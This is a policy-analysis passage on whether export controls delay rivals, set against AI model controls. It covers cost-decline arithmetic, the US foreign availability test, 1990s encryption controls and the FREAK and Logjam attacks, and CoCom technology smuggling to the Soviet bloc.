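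That improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget produces better models each year, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first and keep moving ahead. Pilz and colleagues adapted both ideas from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe's *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of data that training requires.

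The access effect can be very fast. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues imagine that large investors at the frontier reach a given dangerous capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and then by individuals or academic groups. By the time the last group reaches it, the large investors have much stronger models.

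The same model gives a rough estimate of how long a control could delay a group. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that computation per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given score in image recognition about every nine months. Together, those rates would halve the cost of a given performance roughly every six and a half months. If a control doubled the training costs of a group with a fixed budget, the group would have to wait about six and a half months for costs to fall back within its budget. If the control multiplied its costs by ten, the wait would be nearly 22 months. The delay depends only on how far the control raises costs and how fast costs are falling, not on the AI model's original price.

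These months are illustrative, since the rates come from image recognition and predate today's models. The reasoning also covers only groups that train their own models and cannot spend more. A state that immediately doubles its budget spends more money but is not delayed, and someone who steals weights or downloads published ones has no training costs. Pilz and colleagues make the same reservation about their model.

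Toner distinguishes between controls aimed at the frontier and controls aimed at a fixed capability. A frontier control might limit how many countries can build computing clusters with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. It has some chance of lasting because the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising. But the cost of reaching a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, falls over time. Toner writes that it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class cluster to run on a good gaming computer. A chip control could therefore hold back a state that wants to match the best American models while doing almost nothing to stop a gang from getting the capabilities of last year's models.

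Leaders keep advancing as others catch up, so defenders may be able to use a stronger model than attackers have. Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why this may not protect them. First, some tasks have a performance ceiling, as with programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. Near such a ceiling a newer model is hardly better than an old one, although a rich defender can still run more copies. Second, some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attack so strongly that a better model does not help defenders enough.

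### The foreign availability test

American export law contains a partial test of whether a control is worth having. Since 1977 Congress has directed the government not to control products that the Soviet bloc could freely get elsewhere, unless the president decided that national security required it. The current statute, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), requires the Commerce Department to set up a process to determine whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled American one and available in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Its statement of policy, which a later edition of the U.S. Code repeats, states that controls by one country on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective".

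The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four conditions for finding that an item is available abroad. The country must actually be able to obtain the item, from a source outside the United States, in comparable quality and in sufficient quantity. Comparable quality covers function, technical approach, performance, maintenance and service life. For a hostile country, a sufficient quantity is one that meets its military needs, so that American exports would add nothing significant. If an item meets all four conditions, the secretary of commerce lifts the national security control or approves the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse or the president overrides the finding. A president who overrides it must then negotiate with the supplying governments to close off the foreign source.

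The quantity condition is hard to apply to AI because a country can copy an open-weight model without limit and still lack the chips to use it on the scale its army wants. The test also differs from a measurement of delay in two ways. It gives a yes or no answer about what a country can obtain now, so a substitute four months away does not count. And it concerns countries and their military potential, so a finding that China has an equivalent model would be little evidence of what an extortion gang can obtain.

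In practice the test worked slowly. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that Commerce had begun 35 assessments by July 1987 and completed nine. The nine took 16 months on average, against an intended 90 days. Two led Commerce to lift controls, on saws for cutting silicon wafers and on a type of infrared detector. In three cases Commerce decided that its existing rules had not required a licence, and in four it found no foreign equivalent. Evidence was hard to get, and the Defense Department often disputed findings that an item was available abroad but had never disputed the opposite finding. The regulation now allows four months for a decision on an outside claim, by which time an AI developer may well have a newer model on sale.

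The procedure appears to have fallen into disuse. As of June 2026, the regulation still listed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all now NATO members, among the countries to keep controlled goods from. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, an undated notice about the paperwork, puts the number of respondents at two. The regulation also exempts encryption products that the government moved from its munitions list in 1996, so Commerce did not have to apply the test to the software controls that most resemble those on AI.

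According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the withdrawn rule of January 2025 exempted closed models less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, even if they exceeded the general threshold. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the threshold would therefore have risen automatically as developers published stronger models. This would have avoided a long inquiry for each product. However, the rule compared models by the number of operations used to train them, so a published model that achieved the same abilities with less computation would not have raised the threshold far enough.

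Commerce acted on different grounds in June 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order against Anthropic rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He added that such letters need not go through the review by several departments that licence applications receive. An evaluation of that kind can show how much harm people might do with a model, but not, by itself, how much later they would get an equivalent if the government withheld this one.

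### What an investigator can observe

Nobody can measure whether a control works without knowing what it is for. Toner told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of American chip controls, or about how to tell whether they were succeeding. If the goal is delay, an investigator can look at the price of evasion, the quantity that gets through, the quality of what evaders receive, how long followers take to catch up, and how quickly evaders are caught. Each of these measures gives some evidence of delay, but that evidence is biased.

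Price seems the most direct measure. If access to a restricted model costs more on the grey market than from the provider, evaders are paying extra because of the control, and a growing premium suggests that evasion is getting harder. But market prices reflect only completed sales, so they leave out people who found the price too high. Factors other than the control also affect the price. It rises when a model becomes more useful, and it can fall below the official rate when sellers use stolen accounts or pass off a weaker model as the restricted one. A low price may therefore mean that evasion is easy, or that buyers do not trust what they are buying.

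Quantities have a more basic problem, because investigators count only the evaders they catch. Suppose a provider closes 1,000 accounts that banned customers had opened. If it catches one in ten, there were 10,000 such accounts, and if it catches nine in ten, there were about 1,100. The first figure would suggest that the control is in serious trouble, and the second that it works fairly well. Counts also depend on how hard investigators look. S&P Global reported in July 2026 that the Bureau of Industry and Security had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. A measure of evasion based on new listings would have shown none during that period, whether or not evasion had stopped.

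Quality matters because evaders may get something worse than the restricted model. An investigator can test the model they obtain, but its score is an imperfect guide to what an attacker can do with it. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, its measured score, from its real-world capabilities, which may appear abruptly once performance passes some threshold. A model that scores slightly lower might be useless for a long attack in which every step has to succeed, but might work just as well for writing fraudulent emails. Access through a false account may also be less useful than the model's scores suggest if the provider's safeguards still block the most dangerous requests.

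Time to parity is the lag before one developer matches another's model, and later estimates of how far open models trail closed ones measure this kind of lag. Its main defect as a measure of delay is that several controls act at once. A Chinese laboratory that takes eight months to match an American model may have too few chips, no access to the American weights and no legal account with the American provider, and its researchers also have a hard technical problem to solve. The lag reflects all of these. Crediting all of it to one control overestimates that control's effect, and removing one control might make no difference if another still held the laboratory back. Secrecy also causes error, because a state that has reached parity may not announce it.

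Records of detected evaders can be informative if they show how long evaders kept their access as well as how many there were. However, providers know the duration only for the accounts they find, and the longest-lasting accounts are the most likely to be missing, so the average will look too short. A provider could reduce this bias by paying testers to pose as banned customers. It would then know how many attempts the testers made and could calculate the share it caught, but only for methods the testers thought of.

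None of these measures captures people who gave up, because a would-be attacker who quits at an identity check leaves no seizure, closed account or police file. In the invented example, the 20,000 low-skilled individuals wait longest, and their delay would be the hardest to document. Case reports include only people whom the control failed to deter, so they will make almost any control look like a failure. Defenders of a control can also claim as many deterred attackers as they like, because there are no records to check the claim against. If amateur attacks fell after a control began but attacks with unrestricted tools did not, that would be some evidence of deterrence.

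Rivals also respond to controls, so the answer may depend on when someone measures. A restriction can slow a country in its first year but lead it to build its own supply by the fifth. Someone measuring in the first year would miss that reaction, while someone measuring in the fifth might blame the control for an industry the country would have built anyway. Under the previous U.S. export law, as recorded in the U.S. Code, one criterion for foreign policy controls was that other countries' reactions were unlikely to make them ineffective or counterproductive.

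The usual remedy is to compare the restricted field with a similar one that the control did not affect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that open models trail closed ones by ten months in both hacking and mathematics, and a government then restricts access to models only for hacking. Two years later the lag is seven months in hacking and five in mathematics. If both lags would have fallen equally without the control, it has kept open models two months further behind in hacking than they would otherwise have been, even though critics could present the shorter lag as proof that it failed. This estimate assumes that the control did not affect mathematics. If it led researchers to move from hacking to mathematics, it would have sped up progress in mathematics, and the comparison would exaggerate the delay.

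## The encryption controls of the 1990s

Emil Michael of the Pentagon cited past limits on encryption as a precedent when he defended export controls on AI. Critics cite the same limits as proof that governments cannot control software. Unlike the AI controls, the encryption controls are largely over. The strict rules ended in January 2000, and researchers have since counted foreign encryption products and searched the internet for the weak encryption that the rules left behind.

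Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. By the early 1990s any personal computer could do this, but the United States still classed strong encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Unlike the Commerce Department, it did not have to consider whether foreigners could get an equivalent product elsewhere.

### Weakened versions for export

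The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Under a 1992 agreement between the government and the software industry, companies could export mass-market programs under the Commerce Department's lighter rules if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Programs also need a second kind of key to exchange the first one safely. Mathematical shortcuts make this second kind easier to break, so it has to be much longer, and its export limit was 512 bits.

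The fullest study from the time is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Thirteen of the sixteen committee members who wrote it had security clearances. The committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, found a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with one computer that cost $83,000. That computer could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days, but trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,750 years.

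The government made exceptions for users whose security it valued. Banks could buy encryption products of any strength for financial transactions, and American companies could usually get licences for their foreign offices. But these exceptions did not cover everyone with a good reason to want encryption. The National Research Council committee heard of a multinational company with customer support offices in China, where intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the exception for American-controlled firms did not easily apply.

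### PGP and the Bernstein case

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. The first version used a cipher that Zimmermann had designed himself, which turned out to be weak. Volunteers in several countries helped him replace it, and in 1992 they released PGP 2.0, which used a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key. The strong version of PGP was therefore partly foreign work, although people often describe PGP as an American munition that leaked.

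In 1993 the US Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and turned it back into a working program.

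The rules had more effect on companies that had business to lose. One told the National Research Council committee that it had removed all cryptography from a product, even the functions for checking users' identity that the rules allowed, because it expected export hurdles. Such removals are less well known than PGP, which is famous because it got out of the country.

In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged the rules in court after the State Department told him he would need a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court agreed, two to one, but the court then decided to rehear the case before more judges, which cancelled the panel's ruling. The government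 relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final decision on the constitutional question.

### The relaxation of 1999 and 2000

The government gave way in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the new rules allowed companies to export 56-bit products if they submitted plans for products with "recovery features", which would let someone other than the user retrieve the key. The government wanted police and intelligence agencies to have this access. Like the 2026 order against Anthropic, the licence therefore put pressure on developers as well as restricting foreigners' access. Denning and Baugh's *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* (1999) explains that the Commerce Department also applied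 its deemed export rule to encryption.

The pressure for key recovery gave foreign companies a selling point. Cybernetica, an Estonian company, advertised long keys and "no backdoors", and the German company Utimaco promised customers that no national rule required it to deposit their keys with anyone.

Some members of Congress tried to force a broader change. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that committees in both houses approved encryption bills in 1999, but the bills went no further. On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would relax the rules itself, and the new regulations followed on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export retail products with keys of any length after a single government review, and programmers could publish source code if they notified the government.

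According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), officials still reviewed products before sale, collected reports after export, and could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". The government had stopped trying to keep strong encryption from the foreign public but still wanted to know what was on the market.

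The administration probably relaxed the controls partly because they had failed, but it also faced the Bernstein case, the bills in Congress and an industry that wanted to sell online commerce abroad. Any of these could have led it to drop a control that was still slowing someone down, so the relaxation was not necessarily the admission of failure that people often take it to be.

### Counting foreign products

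The main evidence that the controls failed comes from surveys of what foreigners could buy or download. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated a survey that the security company Trusted Information Systems had run from 1993 to 1997. The team, from George Washington University and a commercial laboratory, posted requests for information to specialist mailing lists, searched trade magazines and buyers' guides, and found most of the new products through web searches.

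The researchers identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms that allowed keys longer than 56 bits. The researchers found 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products. They had obtained some of the products over the years and judged them as good, on average, as American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, but the researchers published the list, so anyone could check it.

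Hoffman and colleagues also found signs that the controls had helped foreign competitors. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported in 1998 that Brokat, a German company, entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. In four years it had grown from almost nothing to 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software. Hoffman and colleagues add that some American companies bought foreign firms and left the staff abroad, where export rules were looser.

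*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise 17 years later. Readers of Schneier's security blog and newsletter submitted about 600 products, and the researchers added more from Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub. They found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Germany had the most foreign products, with 112. Of the foreign products, 44 per cent were free and 34 per cent were open source. The researchers saw no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products, though they relied on marketing material.

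They were opposing a different policy, proposals to make American companies build government access into their encryption. They argued that "smart criminals" would switch to foreign products and that such a law would mainly expose innocent users. In support, they drew the usual lesson from the 1990s, writing that the 1999 survey had shown that export restrictions on encryption products "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world."

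The 1999 survey by Hoffman and colleagues could not show what effect the controls had, because it counted the products that existed under them and nobody knows how many there would have been otherwise. Hoffman and colleagues suggested that future researchers combine their counts with economic data to examine the effects of regulation. The number of products is also a poor measure of availability. Schneier and colleagues found fewer foreign products in 2016 than the 1999 survey had, although strong encryption had become much easier to get. Both teams described their counts as incomplete.

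The surveys show that a foreigner who wanted strong encryption in 1999 could find it, often without paying. This is good evidence that the controls didn't keep encryption from determined actors, but it doesn't show how many other people were using it.

### What the controls slowed

The National Research Council committee considered the use of strong encryption as well as its availability. It understood the controls as meant to delay the spread and use of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read less foreign traffic, but they wanted to delay that loss.

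By this standard, the committee concluded, the controls had "a nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". It gave three reasons. First, the controls had clearly limited foreign sales of American products with encryption. Second, very few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in, and a government study had found none. Third, American products made up more than half of world sales of information technology, so leaving encryption out of them affected users everywhere.

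The foreign products on the lists were mostly separate security programs, which people had to find, install and learn to use. Most people use whatever protection comes with their browser or email program. Large companies were reluctant to rely on free software without an established supplier behind it. When the committee examined brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products, it found serious weaknesses. One British program, for example, accepted a one-character key. American products were not necessarily better, since a reviewer with no training in cryptography had opened protected files from four of eight popular American programs in less than two hours.

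Few people used encryption in the United States either, where the law did not restrict it, so the controls alone may not explain the low use abroad. The committee thought that both the controls and a lack of interest in security were probably responsible. Comparing American and foreign users would understate the effect of the controls, because the controls weakened American products as well. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops, but the version on its download site had only export-grade encryption because foreigners could reach the site. Most Americans used the download version because it was easier to get. Microsoft planned to ship a new version of Windows NT everywhere with a 40-bit module.

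The 128-bit Netscape browser was on sale in the United States by February 1996, but most foreigners could not legally get one like it until January 2000, about four years later. The controls probably caused most of that lag, because the software already existed. Foreign customers who cared enough could get strong encryption sooner. By 1999 Baltimore Technologies, an Irish company, sold a program that routed traffic from weak American browsers through its own 128-bit encryption, and Brokat had a similar product. Major powers hardly waited at all. The committee wrote that they tended to use their own systems and that some foreign intelligence targets already had encryption that was unbreakable for practical purposes.

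So the controls slowed ordinary users much more than determined ones, as critics say, but that was partly the government's purpose. An intelligence agency gains when people who would never install PGP send messages in plain text, because some of them are targets or write to targets. The committee accepted that the controls had helped intelligence agencies but expected the benefit to decline. Evidence of how large the benefit was is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the controls' harms.

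The costs were not much clearer. The committee found that estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, because nobody could say what counted as a lost sale. A customer who rejected an American bid might have disliked the encryption or the price. The committee found other effects besides the economic harm that one software association called the controls' "only effect", but it still recommended relaxing the controls and making 56-bit products easy to export. It reasoned that controls could slow the spread of products but not of knowledge, and that keeping some of them would "buy time" for the security agencies to adjust.

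By 1998, the limit that the committee had proposed two years earlier was too low for valuable data. In July of that year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days. A limit that protects ordinary users while leaving their messages readable to a spy agency has to keep rising as computers improve.

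### FREAK and Logjam

Server software still supported export-grade encryption long after the rules changed. Websites had offered it to communicate with weakened browsers used abroad, and many administrators and software makers never removed it. In 2015 researchers found two ways for an attacker to use it against modern browsers.

When a browser connects securely to a website, the two first agree on an encryption method. In the FREAK attack, someone who can intercept the connection alters this negotiation so that the server offers a 512-bit export key, and a programming error makes the browser accept it. The attacker can then break the key and read or change the traffic. When researchers announced the flaw on 3 March 2015, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned every public internet address that offered secure web connections. They found that 36.7 per cent of servers with certificates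 that browsers trusted still accepted export keys and so were at risk, as were 26.3 per cent of all secure web servers and 9.6 per cent of the million most popular domains.

Breaking an export key had become cheap. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers spent about $100 to break the one on the website of the National Security Agency, which had helped to run the export controls. This let them insert content into the public site but gave them no access to the agency's internal network. Many servers kept the same export key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could break it once and use it against many visitors.

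Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced the second attack, Logjam, in May. It exploits a flaw in the protocol itself rather than an error in a particular browser. It affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular domains, 3.4 per cent of sites with trusted certificates and 14.8 per cent of the mail servers that offered encrypted delivery. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains that most of the vulnerable servers used one of two 512-bit primes. After a week of computation on one of these primes, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute.

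These percentages measure exposure, not attacks. An attacker also had to intercept the victim's traffic, and for FREAK the victim needed a faulty browser. Export controls were only part of the cause, since administrators had had 15 years to switch off the old methods. Many acted once they knew of the danger, and within about a week the share of trusted servers open to FREAK had fallen to 6.5 per cent. The websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were still on the list of popular sites at risk. A rule meant to keep foreigners' messages readable had left American government websites exposed 15 years after its repeal, a harm that no estimate made in the 1990s could have included.

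### How far the comparison holds for AI

Open-weight models are the closest match to the encryption software of the 1990s. In 1996 the National Research Council committee wrote that one program taken abroad could be used to make unlimited perfect copies. The same is true of published weights, and a developer cannot recall them, just as Zimmermann could not recall PGP.

Encryption software is easier to make from scratch than a frontier AI model. An encryption algorithm can fit on a page, and a competent programmer can write a working version from a published description, so controls on products could not contain the knowledge. A description is not enough to reproduce a frontier model's weights, because someone still has to gather the data and pay for the training run. Hundreds of foreign companies made or distributed encryption products in 1999, but only a few can train a frontier model. A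 control on closed models could therefore delay other countries for longer than the encryption controls did, unless a capable developer publishes its weights.

The largest open-weight models are also harder to run than PGP, which worked on an ordinary home computer, because they need expensive specialised chips. Hosted models differ from PGP even more, because a provider can withdraw access to them, while nobody could switch off PGP.

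A user who evaded the controls once to get strong encryption had no need to do so again, because trying every key still cannot break a message encrypted with a sound 128-bit cipher in the 1990s. A stolen or downloaded AI model, however, falls behind newer models, so a state that wants to match its rivals has to evade the controls repeatedly.

The Bernstein case may not help developers who want to publish weights. The appeals judges who sided with Bernstein stressed that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and they said their ruling did not extend to all software. Weights are numbers that nobody reads for ideas, so the claim that they are speech would probably be weaker.

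The most important difference between the encryption controls and AI controls is their purpose. The encryption controls worked best against people who used whatever came with their computer, which suited a government that wanted to read foreign messages. AI controls are meant to stop attacks, so slowing ordinary foreign companies and hospitals is a drawback, and slowing casual users helps only where they are marginal actors. The encryption case gives some reason to expect that controls can slow marginal actors, but little evidence of how many there are.

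Anthropic cut off Americans because it could not reliably identify foreigners, much as Netscape had given most Americans weak encryption because it could not keep foreigners away from its download site. The June order, however, left no weakened software behind when it ended. A closer equivalent of export-grade encryption would be a model that a developer had made worse at finding security flaws so that it could sell one version everywhere. Defenders at home would then get the weaker model too, even if no rule required it.

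## Controls on rival states: the Soviet bloc, nuclear weapons and satellites

The encryption controls hardly delayed major powers, which could write their own ciphers. Advanced computers, machine tools and uranium centrifuges are much harder to make, and Western governments spent decades trying to keep them from rival states that had money, spies and patience. These cases are a better test of the claim that determined actors always get what they want. The important questions in each case are how long the rival waited, what the control cost, and what evidence there is for both.

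### CoCom and its gaps

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It had 17 members at its peak, according to the news site The Insider. The members agreed on lists of goods to control, and each government licensed its own exporters. The arrangement was not binding, according to *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, an article from AFSA, the American diplomats' association.

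Much of the evidence on CoCom comes from two panels that the National Academies, the main scientific advisers to the US government, convened in the 1980s and around 1990. Both reviewed classified intelligence. In *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*, the 1987 panel described CoCom's aim as denying the Soviet bloc access to advanced Western technology, or at least delaying it. It is therefore fair to judge CoCom by how long it delayed that access.

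Members read the same lists differently. The National Academies panel found that when it was unclear whether a product needed a licence, American firms tended to refuse the order or ask permission, while foreign firms were more likely to ship the goods. The United States also required foreign companies to get its approval before they resold American goods. Most other members considered this an intrusion on their sovereignty and would not help to enforce it, so the rule mainly bound firms within Washington's reach. American companies and their foreign affiliates submitted about 90 per cent of the applications for approval, by value.

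Soviet buyers could also go through countries outside CoCom. The 1987 panel's chapter on intelligence, *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, described Richard Mueller, a West German dealer who reportedly controlled more than 75 companies at one point. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth many millions of dollars to the Soviet Union. In late 1983 he tried to send seven large VAX computers, American machines useful for designing chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through.

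### The Soviet copies of IBM computers

In 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies began a joint programme to build the Ryad series, general-purpose computers patterned on IBM's System/360. IBM had first produced the 360 in 1964 and 1965, and the first Ryad went into production in 1972. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) put the Soviet bloc about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. The CIA expected the lag to grow, so that Soviet users in the late 1980s would have machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

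Copying IBM's computers was harder than it looked. Ryad's designers learned more from IBM's published and confidential documents than from the IBM machines they obtained, but they had to adapt the designs to different electronic parts. Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on one Ryad model, but an East German model ran an unmodified IBM operating system without trouble. The programme's leaders had chosen IBM's design partly to save time, but at one point the programme was at least three years behind schedule, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*.

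The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated that the American lead ranged from three years in internal memory to more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. Its analysts compared the dates when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products. They thought the lead would be at least several years longer if quality and the number of machines produced were also counted.

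Much of the lag these figures measure had nothing to do with CoCom. The Soviet Union had a working computer in 1951, only two years after the first British machine of the same type. Goodman (1979) argues in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* that it then fell behind largely because its leaders saw little use for computers beyond scientific calculation. He thinks the Soviet military could have had better transistorised machines before 1964 if it had pressed for them. The Soviet government also restricted its specialists' travel, which cut them off from the people who could have taught them most.

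The CIA's 1985 assessment listed about nine reasons for the lag, and Western export controls were not among them. The reasons included weak incentives for managers to risk new technology, factories that put production quotas before quality, and secrecy that led institutes to repeat each other's work.

Permitted sales offer a rough comparison, because they show what the Soviet Union did with the technology it received. A Japanese firm sold it a complete factory for a type of computer memory, delivered in December 1976, the year the firm itself stopped making the product. The factory could in theory produce 120 million bits of memory a year. In its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, less than 5 per cent of its capacity for that period, apparently because Soviet metals were of poor quality. According to AFSA, 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand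 years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers.

These examples suggest that the Soviet Union would have trailed badly even without controls, but they do not show that the controls had no effect. An earlier CIA assessment credited CoCom and American rules with having so far denied the Soviet Union the equipment to mass-produce integrated circuits. Weak microelectronics was one of the main reasons the Ryad computers disappointed. The 1985 assessment added that a complete Western factory, or detailed instruction in how to run one, could at least temporarily narrow a particular gap. The controls probably caused some delay in microelectronics, but nobody has convincingly estimated how long it was.

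Historians disagree about the total effect. A review for the Hoover Institution found that even studies designed to isolate the effect of export controls had not produced substantial evidence that American policy made much difference. Cappiello (2010), in a thesis on the 1960s, argues that policies on both sides widened the gap far more than anyone expected. Both could be right, since a country that manages technology badly may also suffer more when it cannot buy replacements. AFSA treats Moscow's strenuous lobbying against the controls as perhaps the best indirect evidence that they worked. But a government that had to pay smugglers would lobby against the controls even if they only raised its costs and did not delay deliveries.

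### What the Soviet Union paid and what it got

Intelligence sources estimated that the Soviet Union paid at least twice the market price for technology it obtained illegally, according to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*. The panel concluded that the controls raised the cost of buying Western technology but rarely stopped a buyer as sophisticated and well financed as the Soviet Union.

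In 1981 a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell passed on documents about the Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology. They showed that about 70 per cent of the items it obtained were subject to Western controls, and that the share hardly changed when the controls became stricter in the early 1980s. The figure covers only successful acquisitions, not how many attempts failed or how long the successful ones took, so it does not prove that the stricter rules failed.

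According to the same papers, the programme met only about a third of its requirements in a given year, and about half over the five years to 1980. The 1987 panel inferred that Soviet buyers faced some delay, but it could not tell whether that delay had held back any weapons. The papers may overstate the programme's success, since officials wrote them for their superiors.

Senior Western intelligence officials judged that espionage did more for Soviet military power than smuggling did. The Soviet Union had acquired important radar technology through espionage. Export controls do not stop espionage, so the panel thought that evidence of spying could not justify stricter controls on commercial goods.

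The panel considered it generally unproductive to take apart an advanced chip to copy it, because the difficulty lay in the manufacturing process rather than the chip's visible design. Even with all the equipment and instructions, American companies needed considerable time and care to reproduce a product in their own foreign factories. The loss of a few units therefore mattered little for most products. The exception was keystone equipment, the panel's term for equipment that makes other equipment in quantity.

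The best-known breach involved equipment of this kind. In late 1983 and early 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union several computer-controlled milling machines, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controls and software. The sellers obtained export licences by misdescribing the machines. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reports that Soviet factories used them to mass-produce quieter propellers, which made submarines and surface ships substantially harder for the United States to track. It is hard to say how much quieter the machines made the submarines, because the Soviet navy had begun to reduce their noise before the machines arrived. It had also learned a great deal about American naval operations from John Walker, an American who spied for it for nearly two decades.

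In response, Congress passed a law in 1988 barring foreign companies convicted of such sales from the American market for two to five years. The 1991 panel believed that heavier penalties and better checks within companies had limited the number of illegal sales. But diversion through other countries continued through 1990, and the panel saw no overall change in Soviet efforts to acquire technology.

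Despite this effort, the Soviet Union did not catch up. The 1987 National Academies panel estimated that it was five to ten years behind in most technology with both civilian and military uses, and the 1991 panel still put it at least that far behind in most key areas. The Defense Department judged that the United States led in 13 of 20 military technologies in 1986 and 15 of 20 in 1990. The 1987 panel suspected that dependence on Western equipment had preserved or widened the lag, because the Soviet Union kept copying models that were already old. If so, some of what got past CoCom's controls did little to help the Soviet Union compete.

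### What the controls cost Western firms

The costs fell mostly on trade unrelated to the Soviet Union. Controls applied to about 40 per cent of American manufactured exports in 1985, and 90 per cent of licence applications were for sales to non-communist countries. Of the 170 American companies that answered the National Academies panel's survey, 52 per cent said controls had cost them sales in the previous year, and a quarter said they had lost deals with customers in non-communist countries. An American customs officer abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs."

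Consultants to the panel estimated the cost to the American economy at about $9.3 billion a year, including $5.9 billion from lost sales between Western countries and only $1.4 billion from lost sales to the Soviet bloc. They compared the existing rules with a hypothetical system in which every CoCom member applied the same rules, so the estimate mainly reflects the cost of being stricter than allies, rather than the cost of having any controls. The panel published the figure but did not base its recommendations on it.

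The Defense Department made the only major attempt to put a value on the benefits of the controls, in 1985. Its experts examined 79 refused licence applications and estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union between $500 million and $1 billion a year. NATO would have had to spend about the same amount to counter the resulting improvement. But the study assumed that the Soviet Union never got a product if the licence was refused, which is the point in dispute. The panel asked for the data behind the estimates but did not receive it.

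A policy reversal let analysts measure the cost more directly. In April 1984 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for about half the types of laboratory instrument it had controlled, and eight months later it brought many of them back under control. After adjusting for exchange rates and foreign demand, the panel's analysts found that exports rose about 7 per cent above the expected level after the relaxation and fell 12 per cent below it after the controls returned. Nobody could make the same comparison for Soviet laboratories because they did not publish data on the instruments they had been unable to buy.

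The 1991 National Academies panel traced the economic damage almost entirely to rules the United States imposed alone. It added that these rules made little difference to what hostile countries could obtain, unless the United States was effectively the only supplier. Foreign customers turned to other suppliers because they feared Washington might later refuse them spare parts or permission to resell. This supports the critics' complaint about compliant users, but it concerns controls without allied cooperation. Widely shared controls on a short list of goods would have cost much less and might also have worked better.

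### Nuclear weapons and the Khan network

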